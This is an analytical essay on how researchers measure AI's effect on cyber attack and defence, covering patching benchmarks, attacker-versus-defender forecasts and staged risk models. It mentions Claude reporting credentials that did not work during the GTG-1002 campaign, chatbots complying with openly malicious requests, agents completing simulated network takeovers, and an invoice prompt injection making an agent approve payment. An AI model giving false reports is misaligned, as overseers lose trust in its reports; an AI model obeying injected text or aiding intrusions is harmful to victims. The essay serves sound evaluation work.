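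Patching agents soon stopped improving as their budget rose from $5 to $25 per task, but attacking agents on AISI's ranges kept making more progress when given more computing. One possible reason is that an attacking agent can tell that it hasn't got in yet, while a patching agent may stop once the crash is gone, even if the patch is incomplete. If so, defenders would gain more from better tests than from larger budgets.

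Benchmark scores can also depend heavily on how patches are tested. Guo and colleagues report that leading agents scored over 90% on the patching tasks in BountyBench but under 30% on those in SecCodePLT. BountyBench checks whether a patch blocks a human-written exploit, while SecCodePLT uses fuzzing. A patch can easily block one exploit and leave another route open, but the tasks also differ, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

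*PatchBench* cites a later study by Team Atlanta in which general-purpose agents using the best models also did well at patching the flaws from the final. The choice of model mattered more than the software around it. These results are somewhat encouraging for defenders without a research team.

### Installing the fix

Guo and colleagues found no direct research on using AI to install security fixes, the step that protects people, only research on related skills such as correcting configuration errors and setting up servers. A hospital installing a fix also has to test it, make sure that other programs still work with it, and check afterwards that nothing has gone wrong, all on machines that staff are using.

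Suppose the maker of a hospital's software takes 30 days to write a fix and the hospital takes the average 471 days to install it. An AI system that wrote the fix in one day would cut the total by 6%, from 501 days to 472. One that halved the installation time would save about 235 days. Researchers have concentrated on writing fixes faster, where the saving is smaller, probably because they can test fixes on their own computers but can't experiment freely on a hospital's.

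A benchmark for this step could start with a simulated hospital network full of old software and dependencies. In real organisations, researchers could measure the share of affected machines that have the fix after a week, a month and three months, and how often staff have to remove it.

### Do attackers gain more from AI?

Guo and colleagues predict that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They first observe that most defensive techniques also work for attack. Even an agent that installs patches could install malware. This is true, but defenders can also use attackers' techniques to test their own systems. The overlap shows that progress in defence can help attackers too, so the prediction depends on the rest of their argument for why attackers gain more.

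One proposed explanation is that attackers need only one success, while defenders have to guard against everything. An attacker can therefore use an unreliable model and try again when it fails, but a defender who installs a faulty patch may shut down a working system. The results above strongly support the point about faulty patches. The claim that attackers need only one success is weaker, because it applies only to the initial break-in, and Lockheed Martin argues that defenders need only one success after that.

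The delay in installing security fixes is the best support for the argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can study a published fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack machines that don't have it yet. AI can speed up this work immediately, while hospitals and other slow organisations still take months to install fixes. Attackers also care more about scale than reliability, so they can ignore failures and move on to the next target. That fits CISA's account of how attackers use ARTEX.

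The economic part of the argument is more speculative. If attacks become cheaper and defence more expensive, smaller organisations may give up some protections, which would make attacks even more profitable. Guo and colleagues support this with a mathematical model in the second version of their paper, but a model can't measure how much costs have changed. They also offer the hypothesis that attackers and defenders may find different flaws because AI output is partly random. There is at least some overlap, since maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

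Guo and colleagues' survey of experts supports the same conclusion. Respondents rated the balance on a scale from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten. They describe the two-year average as a 31.7% advantage to attackers. That percentage is how far the average falls below 50, as a share of 50, and doesn't mean 31.7% more attacks or losses.

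The survey is weak evidence about whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more. The researchers emailed colleagues and asked them to pass it on, 129 people opened it, and 34 finished. Even for a random sample, if about 40 people answered each question, the margin of error would be roughly eight points for the two-year average and seven for the five-year average. The five-year result is therefore barely distinguishable from an even balance. Opinions also differed widely, and about 29% of respondents expected defenders to benefit more within two years. The ten-year average may owe more to opposing predictions cancelling out than to a shared belief in balance.

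The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an American expert consultation, also predicts that near-term advances will favour attackers, because AI shortens important stages of an attack. The prediction is informed support for that view, but it is another forecast.

The best case for defenders starts with their control over the source code and network design, and their ability to get new models before the public does. Once they fix a flaw, it is gone from every updated copy, and attackers have to find another. AI could also help defenders rewrite old programs in safer languages or prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, which used to take specialists years. One survey respondent argued that AI can spread "the easier side of security", such as filtering phishing emails and installing known fixes, and that most attacks target the weaknesses these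 measures address.

Much of this case depends on fixes being installed quickly. It is convincing for a browser maker like Mozilla, which can send updates directly to its users, but much less so for a hospital that takes more than a year to install a fix. In the short term, attackers probably gain more than defenders when the target is slow to install fixes, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that they gain more against defenders in general.

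### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test AI defence tools by giving them to randomly chosen organisations a year before others. The trial would need to be very large if it measured the effect on real attacks. If 10% of organisations had a serious intrusion each year without the tools, and the tools halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). If the rate without the tools were only 1%, they would need nearly 4,700 per group.

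Authorised testers could reduce these numbers by attacking every organisation in the trial, some with current AI agents and others with ordinary tools. The trial would then cover all four combinations of attack and defence with and without AI, so researchers could compare how much AI changed each side's results. They would have to count false alarms, staff hours and interrupted services as well as break-ins, because a defence that blocks attacks by shutting the company down isn't useful.

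To test the argument about delay, researchers would only need to measure how long attackers take to use a flaw after its fix comes out and how long defenders take to install the fix, for the same flaws across many organisations. If AI shortens the attackers' time more than the defenders', unpatched machines are exposed for longer and attackers are gaining. If most machines have the fix before the first attack, the main reason to expect attackers to win in the short term no longer holds.

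## Can results for single stages be combined into a measure of a whole attack?

A trial of that kind would show how much AI changes the outcome of whole attacks. Until someone runs one, researchers mostly have results for individual stages. Some have tried to combine these into a single figure by adding up what each stage costs the attacker or by multiplying the chances of getting through each one.

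### A shopping basket of attacks

The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind is about costs. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months, which puts such attacks out of reach for most criminals. If AI did the work in a day, many more people could afford them. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and evaluators could track the price of a basket of attacks as new models come out. This takes four steps:

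1. Choose the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues picked seven attack patterns that are common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. These are phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic), interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input), zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers).
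2. Find the bottlenecks. For each pattern, they looked for the stages that cost human attackers the most time, labour or expertise, or that are hard to repeat against many targets. In phishing, these are researching the victim, preparing the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim.
3. Test a model on the bottlenecks and measure how much cheaper it makes them.
4. Combine the savings into a "cost differential score", possibly a weighted average that gives more weight to common or critical attacks and stages.

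*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) counts a stage as a bottleneck if experts estimate that it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. This threshold is so low that if resources were spread evenly over the seven stages of the kill chain, each would take about 14% and count as a bottleneck. The rule excludes stages that take few resources but doesn't identify the one that limits the attacker most.

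Still, the time each stage takes is a sensible place to start, because speeding up a short stage can't change the total much. If attackers really spend about 80% of their time moving through the network, an AI system that made all their other work instant would save them only about 20% of their time.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the cost differential score but don't give a value for any model. The closest they come is a chart of how much AI might reduce the cost of each stage of each attack pattern. Calculating a score would require the cost of each stage with and without AI, but their trial recorded only whether the model succeeded.

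An average could also be misleading. Suppose AI halves the cost of six of an attack's seven stages, but a particular criminal still can't carry out the seventh. The average saving across the stages is 43%, yet the criminal can't complete the attack.

### What the 12,000 records contain

The choice of attack patterns relied partly on more than 12,000 records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The first version of the framework and Google DeepMind's announcement, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), both describe these as "real-world attempts to use AI in cyberattacks". The abstract of a later version refers to AI involvement in cyber incidents, although the main text still calls the records attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls them "real-world AI-powered cyber incidents".

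These descriptions mean very different things. An attempt to use AI may be no more than asking a chatbot how to sign an Outlook plug-in, one of the examples Rodriguez and colleagues give. The term "AI-powered incident" suggests that an attack took place and that AI was important to it.

The first version supports the weaker description. It explains that Google's analysts studied how known state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Rodriguez and colleagues also used a separate dataset of actual cyber incidents, which may be how the two became confused. (The announcement's phrase "in 20 countries" adds to the confusion, because the countries are where the groups came from, not necessarily where they attacked.)

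The difference affects the framework because Rodriguez and colleagues used the records to judge which AI-assisted attacks were most likely. If a stage appears often in the records, these groups often asked about it, perhaps because it was difficult, because chatbots are good at it, or because the groups were only learning. The records are also weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who may ask for help with other things.

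### The trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rodriguez and colleagues tried out the third step in early 2025 on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 50 new challenges and let the model run up to 30 commands in each attempt.

| Difficulty | What a challenge requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw that isn't well hidden | 4 of 8 |
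| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight and building something complicated | 1 of 12 |

The model solved 11 challenges in total. The text of the first version gives 12, with six easy challenges and no hard ones, but its list of solved challenges matches the table.

A challenge counts as solved here if the model succeeded at least once. The model succeeded in 209 of its 1,270 attempts (16%), and made about 25 attempts per challenge on average. It succeeded in 10% of its attempts at the one hard challenge.

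Gemini solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators should give more attention to evasion, which most tests neglected. That is good advice, but they also point out that the evasion challenges seldom required a long series of exactly correct commands, which Gemini was bad at. Its higher score on evasion may therefore reflect the format of the challenges more than skill at avoiding detection.

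The evaluators judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one. That judgement was reasonable, but newer models have since completed AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

### Multiplying the stages

Success rates are easier to combine than costs. If an attack has *n* stages and *p*ᵢ is the chance of getting through stage *i*, the simplest formula for the chance of completing the attack is

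*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose an AI agent that attacks Fennick has to get through five stages. Its success rates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.17 |
| First stage always succeeds | 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Success rate at the last stage doubles | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.35 |
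| Five independent tries at the last stage | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵) | 0.49 |

Perfecting the first stage hardly helps, because its success rate is already 0.9. The bottleneck in this formula is the stage with the lowest success rate, which needn't be the most expensive one. For example, sending a fraudulent email costs almost nothing but usually fails.

GPT-4o's score of 0.2% on SecCodePLT came from the same formula. A model that succeeded 29% of the time at each of the five steps would also score 0.2%, so the low figure doesn't show that GPT-4o can do almost nothing.

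Small errors also add up. If all five rates are a tenth too low, the product is 41% too low.

Each rate must also be the model's chance of getting through a stage. Gemini's results for the four skills are the shares of challenges it solved at least once, so multiplying them would give a number (0.08%) with no useful meaning. The result for exploiting vulnerabilities also seems to rest on a single success in 16 challenges, so the true share for similar challenges could be anywhere from 1% to 28% (95% Wilson interval).

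### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact if each rate is the chance of success *given that the earlier stages of the same attack have succeeded*. Researchers usually test each stage separately, however. If they multiply the success rates from those tests, they assume that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

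The stages of a real attack aren't independent, because a company that neglects one protection often neglects others. Suppose half of all companies are poorly protected and half are well protected. At each of five stages, an agent succeeds 90% of the time against the poorly protected companies and 10% of the time against the others. Its average success rate is 50% at every stage, so multiplying the five rates gives a 3% chance of completing an attack. But the agent gets through all five stages at 59% of the poorly protected companies and almost none of the others, so its real chance is about 30%.

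The formula can also give too high a figure. A separate test of a later stage often gives the model a working login and a clear description of the network. In a real attack, the model has to use whatever it obtained earlier. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, and a test that supplied working ones would have hidden this problem.

Retries cause a different error. The 0.49 in the table is calculated as if each of the five tries had an independent 30% chance of success. But if the agent fails because it lacks some skill, it will probably fail the next four times for the same reason. In the extreme case, it always succeeds against 30% of servers and never against the rest. Five tries are then no better than one, and the chance of completing the attack stays at 0.17.

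In the trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash, 39 of the 50 challenges remained unsolved after about 25 attempts each. If every attempt had had the same 16% chance of success, the expected number unsolved would have been less than one. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes got stuck trying slight variations of the same approach.

Treating an attack as a fixed sequence of stages also leaves out the attacker's choices. Suppose the agent has a second way to complete the last stage, with a 40% chance of success. If it can try both ways and they fail independently, its chance at that stage rises from 0.3 to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 0.34. If it can try only one, it should choose the better one, which gives it a 0.23 chance of completing the attack. An attacker may also skip stages. For example, someone who has bought Owen's password doesn't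 need to send him an invoice.

Price statisticians have a similar problem when shoppers switch from beef to chicken because beef has become expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues want to keep updating their basket, which would account for lasting changes in how people attack but not for an attacker who changes plans halfway through.

Finally, a failed try may alert the defenders. If each failure at the last stage has a 50% chance of getting the agent thrown out of Fennick's network, its chance of passing that stage within five tries falls from 0.83 to 0.46. Its chance of completing the attack is then 0.27, and more tries would add almost nothing. If each failure instead has a 20% chance of getting it thrown out, its chance of completing the attack is 0.38.

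These errors don't all go in the same direction, so no standard adjustment can correct for them. But researchers could measure their combined effect on a cyber range by testing a model on each stage separately, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with the model's success rate in complete runs.

### Why success rates are not risk

Even an accurate success rate for whole attacks would not be enough to measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers also need to know how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm they would do with it.

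They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little expertise, and helps them get past defences or at least doesn't make them easier to catch. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write good phishing emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck.

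Cormac Herley argues that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, tests of whether models can write convincing emails don't measure the skill those scammers need.

This casts doubt on the statistics that link ChatGPT to a surge in social engineering, but it is not conclusive. Counts of reported phishing don't show whether the emails became more successful, and people may not report an email they never recognise as fraudulent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

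They applied the same reasoning to chatbots as assistants for attackers. They wrote two versions of each of 100 technical requests based on ATT&CK, one that revealed a malicious purpose and one that was neutral and more detailed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 64–81% of the openly malicious requests and 90–99% of the neutral ones. The models' answers to the neutral requests were correct 55%, 52% and 33% of the time, respectively.

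Despite the high rate of compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. The chatbots sped up known techniques a little, but they didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale or turn novices into attackers. The rating is a judgement, because the paper gives no rule for weighing these factors. None of the requests was about getting into a network or moving between machines, so the chatbots might have been more or less useful at those stages.

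Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers can't test everything and need some way to set priorities, though they agree that their list of factors is probably incomplete. They are answering the objection that evaluators should track all capabilities as an early warning, because nobody can predict which ones attackers will adopt. They point to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make an AI system misread it. Thousands of papers have studied these since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no documented case of a criminal using the sophisticated methods in those papers to cause harm.

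Lukošiūtė and Swanda's factors have held up better than their conclusion about chatbots. They warned that the risk would be considerably higher if attackers had an open-source tool that automated the later parts of an attack. ARTEX is close to such a tool, and by their criteria its low cost and wide reach make it a more serious risk than a chatbot that answers half of an attacker's questions correctly.

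### Letting experts supply the missing numbers

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to quantify these factors, starting with a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The study covered one step, creating and deploying malware, in a criminal group's phishing attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

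The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. On average, they thought the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

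Models have since come close to a perfect score on Cybench. If the experts were right, the group is now 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed at this step as it would be without AI. But the experts disagreed widely, and only seven answered every question. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

A much larger study followed, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one, the expected loss per year is

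*R* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from a successful one. If AI raised each of these by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high. The formula also puts capability uplift and throughput uplift on the same scale, since doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as doubling the chance of success.

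Murray and colleagues estimate *P* by multiplying the success rates of the ATT&CK tactics that the attack requires. They deal with some of the problems described above by having experts estimate each rate on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. The model also distinguishes between cases in which an attacker with several techniques for the same tactic needs all of them, can try each of them, or has to choose one.

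The model leaves other problems to the experts. An attacker may move between machines many times, for example, but the experts must give a single probability that accounts for every move and any advantage gained from earlier ones. The model also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure.

### How the estimates were made

Murray and colleagues first used public data and expert reviews to estimate how each scenario would play out without AI. They then asked experts how each factor would change as models solved harder tasks on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.

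This is slow work. A single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, required 50 estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only this scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

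The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses instead of a single number.

### What came out

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more.

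The result for phishing shows how much the estimates depend on judgement. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to use tasks involving puzzles and software flaws to guess how much a model would help with writing fraudulent emails.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent reduction came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

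Human experts and Claude both estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if *N*, *A* and *D* were all 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. The human experts did predict a much larger increase in total risk than Claude, in places more than ten times larger.

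This doesn't show that the human experts were right. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer however capable the model was. Claude sometimes predicted that a model able to solve harder tasks would help less, which makes no sense if that model can also solve all the easier ones.

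Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have full access to AI, with no effective safeguards, and they don't include any response from defenders. Although Swanda also co-wrote the paper on adoption, this study doesn't model adoption separately. Adoption affects the results only as far as the experts considered it when they estimated the number of attackers and attempts.

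They hope that publishing specific numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is the best argument for the approach. Publishing them worked to some extent for the small-company scenario, where people disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. It can't work in the same way for the eight scenarios in which one language model supplied all the estimates with AI.

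Measurements could replace some of the experts' estimates. For example, a controlled trial could measure how much AI helps people with one step. The numbers of attackers and failed attempts would be harder to measure, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

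## What do staged frameworks fail to measure?

A calculation based on a list of attack stages misses anything the list omits. The lists are still useful because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, the kill chain gives people a common language for attacks and shows defenders where they can intervene. For example, if tests show that AI writes better fake invoices, Fennick can improve its mail filter, and if they show that AI moves faster between machines, it can put the designs behind a separate login.

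A list also shows gaps in testing. Missotten and colleagues mapped six hacking benchmarks to ATT&CK's tactics and found that two of the benchmarks had no tasks on moving from one machine to another, a gap their scores would not reveal. But it is a mistake to read such a map as a measurement of what AI can do.

### Use and ability

The four evidence tiers rank abilities by how widely people have seen AI use them, so a strong ability that nobody has used gets a lower tier than a weak one in common use. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run, but that result alone supports only the second tier. Reconnaissance reached the third tier because two hacking groups asked a chatbot questions. Anyone using the tiers to decide which ability is more worrying would rank these two in the wrong order.

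Measuring use suits Guo and colleagues' aim of tracking impact, because use is closer to harm than a test score is. An ability can stay unused for a long time, as adversarial examples did when they filled thousands of papers without any documented crime. But tiers based on use give poor early warning, because an attack stage should reach the third tier only after somebody has attacked a real system. The finding that AI has influenced defence less than attack is also about use, and models could still be equally good at both.

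### Empty boxes and single reports

The lowest grade doesn't distinguish failed attempts from no attempts. If researchers had tried to install fixes with AI at 30 hospitals and failed every time, they could be fairly confident that the success rate at similar hospitals was below about 10%. (After *n* failures in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*.) If nobody had tried, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

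The two situations are hard to tell apart in a literature search because researchers seldom publish failures. That is a good reason to mark the box "NA", as the third version of the survey does for deployment.

Some kinds of attack are missing from the frameworks entirely. Guo and colleagues left out attacks on cryptographic protocols because they considered them beyond AI's current capabilities. Any survey has to limit its scope, but this limit depends on a forecast, and if the forecast turned out to be wrong, their table would have no row for recording it.

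One report of a real case can raise a whole stage to the third tier, which favours broad stages. If each sub-step had an independent 20% chance of a published case, a stage with one sub-step would have a 20% chance of reaching the third tier, and a stage with five would have a 67% chance. The grade also can't fall, because later failures don't erase the report.

One well-documented case may be enough for an early warning, since it proves that the capability exists. Guo and colleagues also colour each sub-step separately in a figure, so the distortion comes only from giving the whole stage one grade.

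A grade also doesn't include a date, success rate or price. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts can get the same grade as one that works every time, and an old report counts as much as a new one. Recording these details would help, but many of them would be missing, even for a campaign as well documented as GTG-1002.

### Where one stage ends

Guo and colleagues put the search for flaws under weaponisation. Rodriguez and colleagues put research on publicly known flaws under reconnaissance, but research on flaws in one remote-management protocol under delivery and exploitation. They list reverse engineering of security software under both headings.

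A single paper can also classify similar actions inconsistently. Guo and colleagues put credential theft under command and control, but they discuss INDRIK SPIDER, which took credentials from a cloud storage service, under actions on objectives. Both choices are defensible, but they affect how much evidence is counted at each stage.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, show how far experts can disagree about labels. They compared the detection rules in three commercial security products, whose vendors tag each rule with ATT&CK techniques. At least two of the products had rules for each of 37 threats, such as a particular malicious program or hacking group. For 19 of these, no two products shared any technique label.

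Some of the disagreement arises because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may watch for different ones. But vendors also disagreed about rules that would respond to the same event. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a standard tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic filed its rule under command and control, while Splunk filed its rule under exfiltration, the tactic of getting stolen data out. Depending on the rule, an analyst might conclude from the same event that someone was trying to control the machine or was already stealing data from it.

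A member of MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that such inconsistency may not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That is plausible for detection, because a second description may help an analyst notice something, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to count. Missotten and colleagues give a better answer, which is that benchmarks can't be compared without some mapping. They also put their data online, so anyone who would draw the boundaries differently can recount.

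### Skills that belong to no stage

At every stage an attacker has to plan, notice failures and try something else. Irregular calls this "orchestration" in its description of CyScenarioBench. It includes working out which stolen login works on which machine, and deciding whether to explore one machine further or move to the next.

According to Irregular, models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own mistakes. Its article gives no figures for this, but AISI saw similar failures in older models on its ranges. These failures suggest that tests of single tasks overestimate risk, because a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores imply. Irregular instead concludes that such tests "underestimate operational risk". That would be true of a model that was mediocre at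 each task but good at finding another route when one failed.

A tick beside "persistence" also doesn't show how many times intruders secured a lasting foothold. Security Boulevard (2026) points out that real attacks loop, with intruders securing a foothold on one machine, then moving to another and doing the same there.

Sometimes a tick for a stage is even weaker evidence of the matching skill. About 11% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a set of hacking puzzles, carry the persistence label, although the puzzles mostly involve one machine and never require moving to another. A puzzle that ends when the model finds the flag also gives it little reason to keep its access. Missotten and colleagues suspect that the label reflects how the puzzles work more than any ability to stay inside a company's network.

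Their mapping also shows that a benchmark with broader coverage can be less realistic. The benchmark 3CB has tasks for 13 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed, while MHBench has tasks for only 10. But 3CB has about one target machine per challenge, and MHBench has networks of 25 to 50 machines. Missotten and colleagues consider MHBench the strongest of the six in concept, despite its narrower coverage.

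A supporter of staged frameworks could reply that these skills need their own tests, alongside those for single stages. Irregular proposes three levels of testing. A task-level test covers one skill and leaves out sequencing. A path-level test covers several linked steps but only part of an operation. A campaign-level test covers a whole attack with several possible routes, but it is hard to design and loses its value if the solution gets into a model's training data.

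### Half the steps

The best run in AISI's original study of The Last Ones completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured by an expert's time. Weighting steps by time seems a natural way to correct for this, but little is known about how long each step takes in real attacks.

The usual evidence is the 80% estimate for time spent moving through the network. Missotten and colleagues took it from a 2016 white paper by a company called SmokeScreen, which is no longer available at its original address. They support it with two newer figures, the 11-day median before anyone notices an intruder and the average of five days in 2023 between the release of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw. Neither figure measures how much work an attacker does, because the 11 days can include time the intruder spends waiting, and the five days don't show how long a break-in takes.

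Human time may also be the wrong way to weight steps for a model, because a task that takes people a long time can be easy for a model and a quick one can be impossible. Still, even unweighted step counts can show progress before any model completes an attack. In AISI's original study, no model completed a full attack, but the newest completed nearly six times as many steps as the oldest. That is good evidence of improvement, though it doesn't mean the newest model was nearly six times as capable.

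### Attackers and attacks that don't fit

Analysts based both the kill chain and ATT&CK on the habits of human intruders. MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, and that the most common misconception about it is that it lists every kind of attack. If an AI agent invented a new method, ATT&CK would probably not include it until someone had caught the agent and published a report.

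The more immediate gap is that staged frameworks don't measure speed or scale, which is where CISA sees the effect of ARTEX. A map of the techniques used would look the same whether one person attacked one company over a month or an agent attacked 2,000 companies in a day.

This limitation matters less when defenders use ATT&CK as a guide. If AI agents use known techniques, known defences against them should still help. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year, so it can include new methods fairly soon after they become public.

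Any list of steps is hard to apply to a test without a planned route. Before the Zero Energy runs, nobody could have listed the steps a model had to complete. Researchers can label the actions in the records afterwards, but a model that found a shortcut would then be credited with fewer steps than one that took a longer route.

Some attacks skip most of the stages. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a model of how external adversaries break in and operate. Suppose instead that an engineer at Fennick who already has access to the designs uses AI to pick out the most valuable ones and sells them. The last stage still describes what she did, but she needs no delivery, exploitation or installation, so Fennick can't stop her by blocking those stages.

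The fraudsters in the Hong Kong video call needed no malicious program either. Guo and colleagues grade attacks on people separately, so a total across the seven stages leaves out what may be AI's largest effect so far. They found that AI-driven attacks on people were already happening on a large scale, while most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research.

Attacks on AI systems are harder to assign to a stage. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. If Fennick let an AI agent handle its invoices, a sentence hidden in an invoice might cause the agent to approve a payment. This could count as delivery, exploitation or a kind of fraud. Guo and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of AI systems separately, and MITRE has a separate catalogue for them, ATLAS. Separate lists are probably better than extending the old stages to cover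 these attacks, as long as nobody assumes that one list covers the whole subject.

### ATT&CK coverage as a score

MITRE has warned for years against treating ATT&CK as a checklist to complete, and Strom and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to expect coverage of every technique. For example, intruders sometimes run a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, but support staff run it too. An alarm for every use would overwhelm analysts, so recording each use may be enough. Even that record would not show an intruder who got the same information with a different command.

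An attack technique can often be carried out in several ways, just as there are several ways to make a Windows computer run a program at set times. If eight ways are known, the usual coloured chart would give a green box both to a company whose rules can detect two of them and to one that detects all eight. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) and her team at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense try to fix this by counting the distinct ways, which they call implementations. The first company's coverage would then be 2/8.

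Feffer also scores the quality of detection on robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well it separates malicious from ordinary activity. This is a clear improvement, though the count of eight implementations is still a convention. Her team built the list from existing examples, using a language model to sort them, and an attacker may know of an implementation that isn't on it.

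A coverage score can hide a great deal. Virkud and colleagues found that the three commercial products they studied had rules for 48–55% of ATT&CK's techniques, but only 25–26% once low- and medium-risk rules were removed. None of the products covered 53 of the 191 techniques. Some of these happen where the products can't observe them, such as an intruder's search through a company's social media. Rules for others would set off so many false alarms that a product with full coverage might well be worse than one with half.

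Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* notes that MITRE's evaluations of security products avoid scoring or ranking participants. It argues that detecting an attack modelled on a known group should be the minimum expected of a product. But Strom and colleagues suggest comparing the coverage of similar products before buying one. This comparison can reveal a large gap in coverage, but it is poor evidence that a product with 55% coverage is better than one with 48%.

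An AI benchmark with one task for a technique also tests just one way of carrying it out, and a model that passes may be unable to use the other seven.

### Repairing the kill chain

Criticism of the kill chain predates AI agents. In a 2014 article for Dark Reading, an online security magazine, Giora Engel complained that it encouraged companies to focus on keeping malware out. Most of its stages concern getting malware in and running it, while nearly everything an intruder does afterwards falls into the last stage. Engel's company sold tools for detecting intruders already inside, but the criticism is valid. Missotten and colleagues note that attackers often use programs already on the victim's machines, without installing malware.

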